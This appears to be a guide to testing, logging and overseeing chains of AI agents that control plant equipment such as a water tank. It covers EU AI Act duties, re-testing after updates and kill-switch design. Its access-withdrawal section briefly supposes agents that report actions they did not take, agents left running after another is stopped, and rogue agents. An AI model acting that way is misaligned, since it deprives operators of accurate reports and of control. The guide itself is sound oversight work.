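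The EU AI Act imposes legal duties, but not on every plant. It classes AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain products that need an outside safety assessment, such as some machinery. Its definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, so a chain that runs a drinking-water tank might qualify. However, the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, which might exclude AI used for ordinary control. The list of infrastructure does not include chemical plants.

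The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness. These requirements were originally due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so an assessor should check the current legal text. The Act regulates "AI systems" and has no specific rules for handoffs between agents or for deciding whether agents from several suppliers form one system.

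Reid and colleagues conclude that assessors still need new standards for evaluating whole groups of agents. Until those exist, a plant has to write its own acceptance criteria, preferably before it sees the test results.

### Testing again after a change

Reid and colleagues argue that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, and that any agent needs re-testing after a software update. The same applies to a chain that has passed its tests and then gets a new model, message format, digital twin or gate limit.

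If repeating every test would take too long, the team can rerun the fault cases for the changed stage and every later one, then run a smaller set on the whole chain. If an LLM judge scores the tests, the team should also compare its verdicts with human ones again.

Even a large rise in the failure rate is hard to detect with a small test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 435 runs of each version. Ten successful runs after an update are therefore very weak evidence that the failure rate has not risen.

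Suppliers of hosted models can also change them without involving the plant. The contract should fix the model version and require notice of any change. The plant can also run a short set of standard cases every day as an extra check.

### Records, and when to withdraw write access

Investigators can find the first wrong message only if the plant has kept all of them. For each decision, the record should contain:

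- the raw readings, with the times of measurement
- every handoff, including rejected proposals and the reasons for rejection
- the versions of the models, prompts, twin and gate
- the time each stage took
- the command sent, the valve's measured response and any action by an operator.

CISA and its partners also advise that logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. Fixed code should write the logs. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but a plant with only a few faults a year will need to keep them longer.

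The plant should also decide in advance when the chain loses its write access. Reasonable conditions for the tank include:

- a command reaches the controller without passing the gate
- an agent reports an action that the controller's log does not contain
- a model or prompt changes without a new test
- the level gauge and the chain's estimate differ by more than 5 points for ten minutes
- the chain misses a deadline during a real fault.

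The plant can also use the test statistics to set a threshold for withdrawing access. If the tests supported a failure rate of 1% and the plant has 20 faults a year, the chance of two or more bad responses in a year is less than 2%. If that happens, the plant should assume that the tests underestimated the failure rate and withdraw access until it knows why.

Withdrawing the agents' access has to work without their cooperation. The code that writes setpoints should refuse their credentials, cancel any waiting commands and start the fallback. Reid and colleagues point out that a change in permissions must interrupt a task already under way, and that stopping one agent can leave others it started still running. The team should test this by withdrawing access halfway through a simulated fault, when the valve is in an unusual position and the operator has to take over.

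In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). A plant can add the chain to its existing emergency plan and name a person on every shift who can withdraw the chain's access without asking anyone else.
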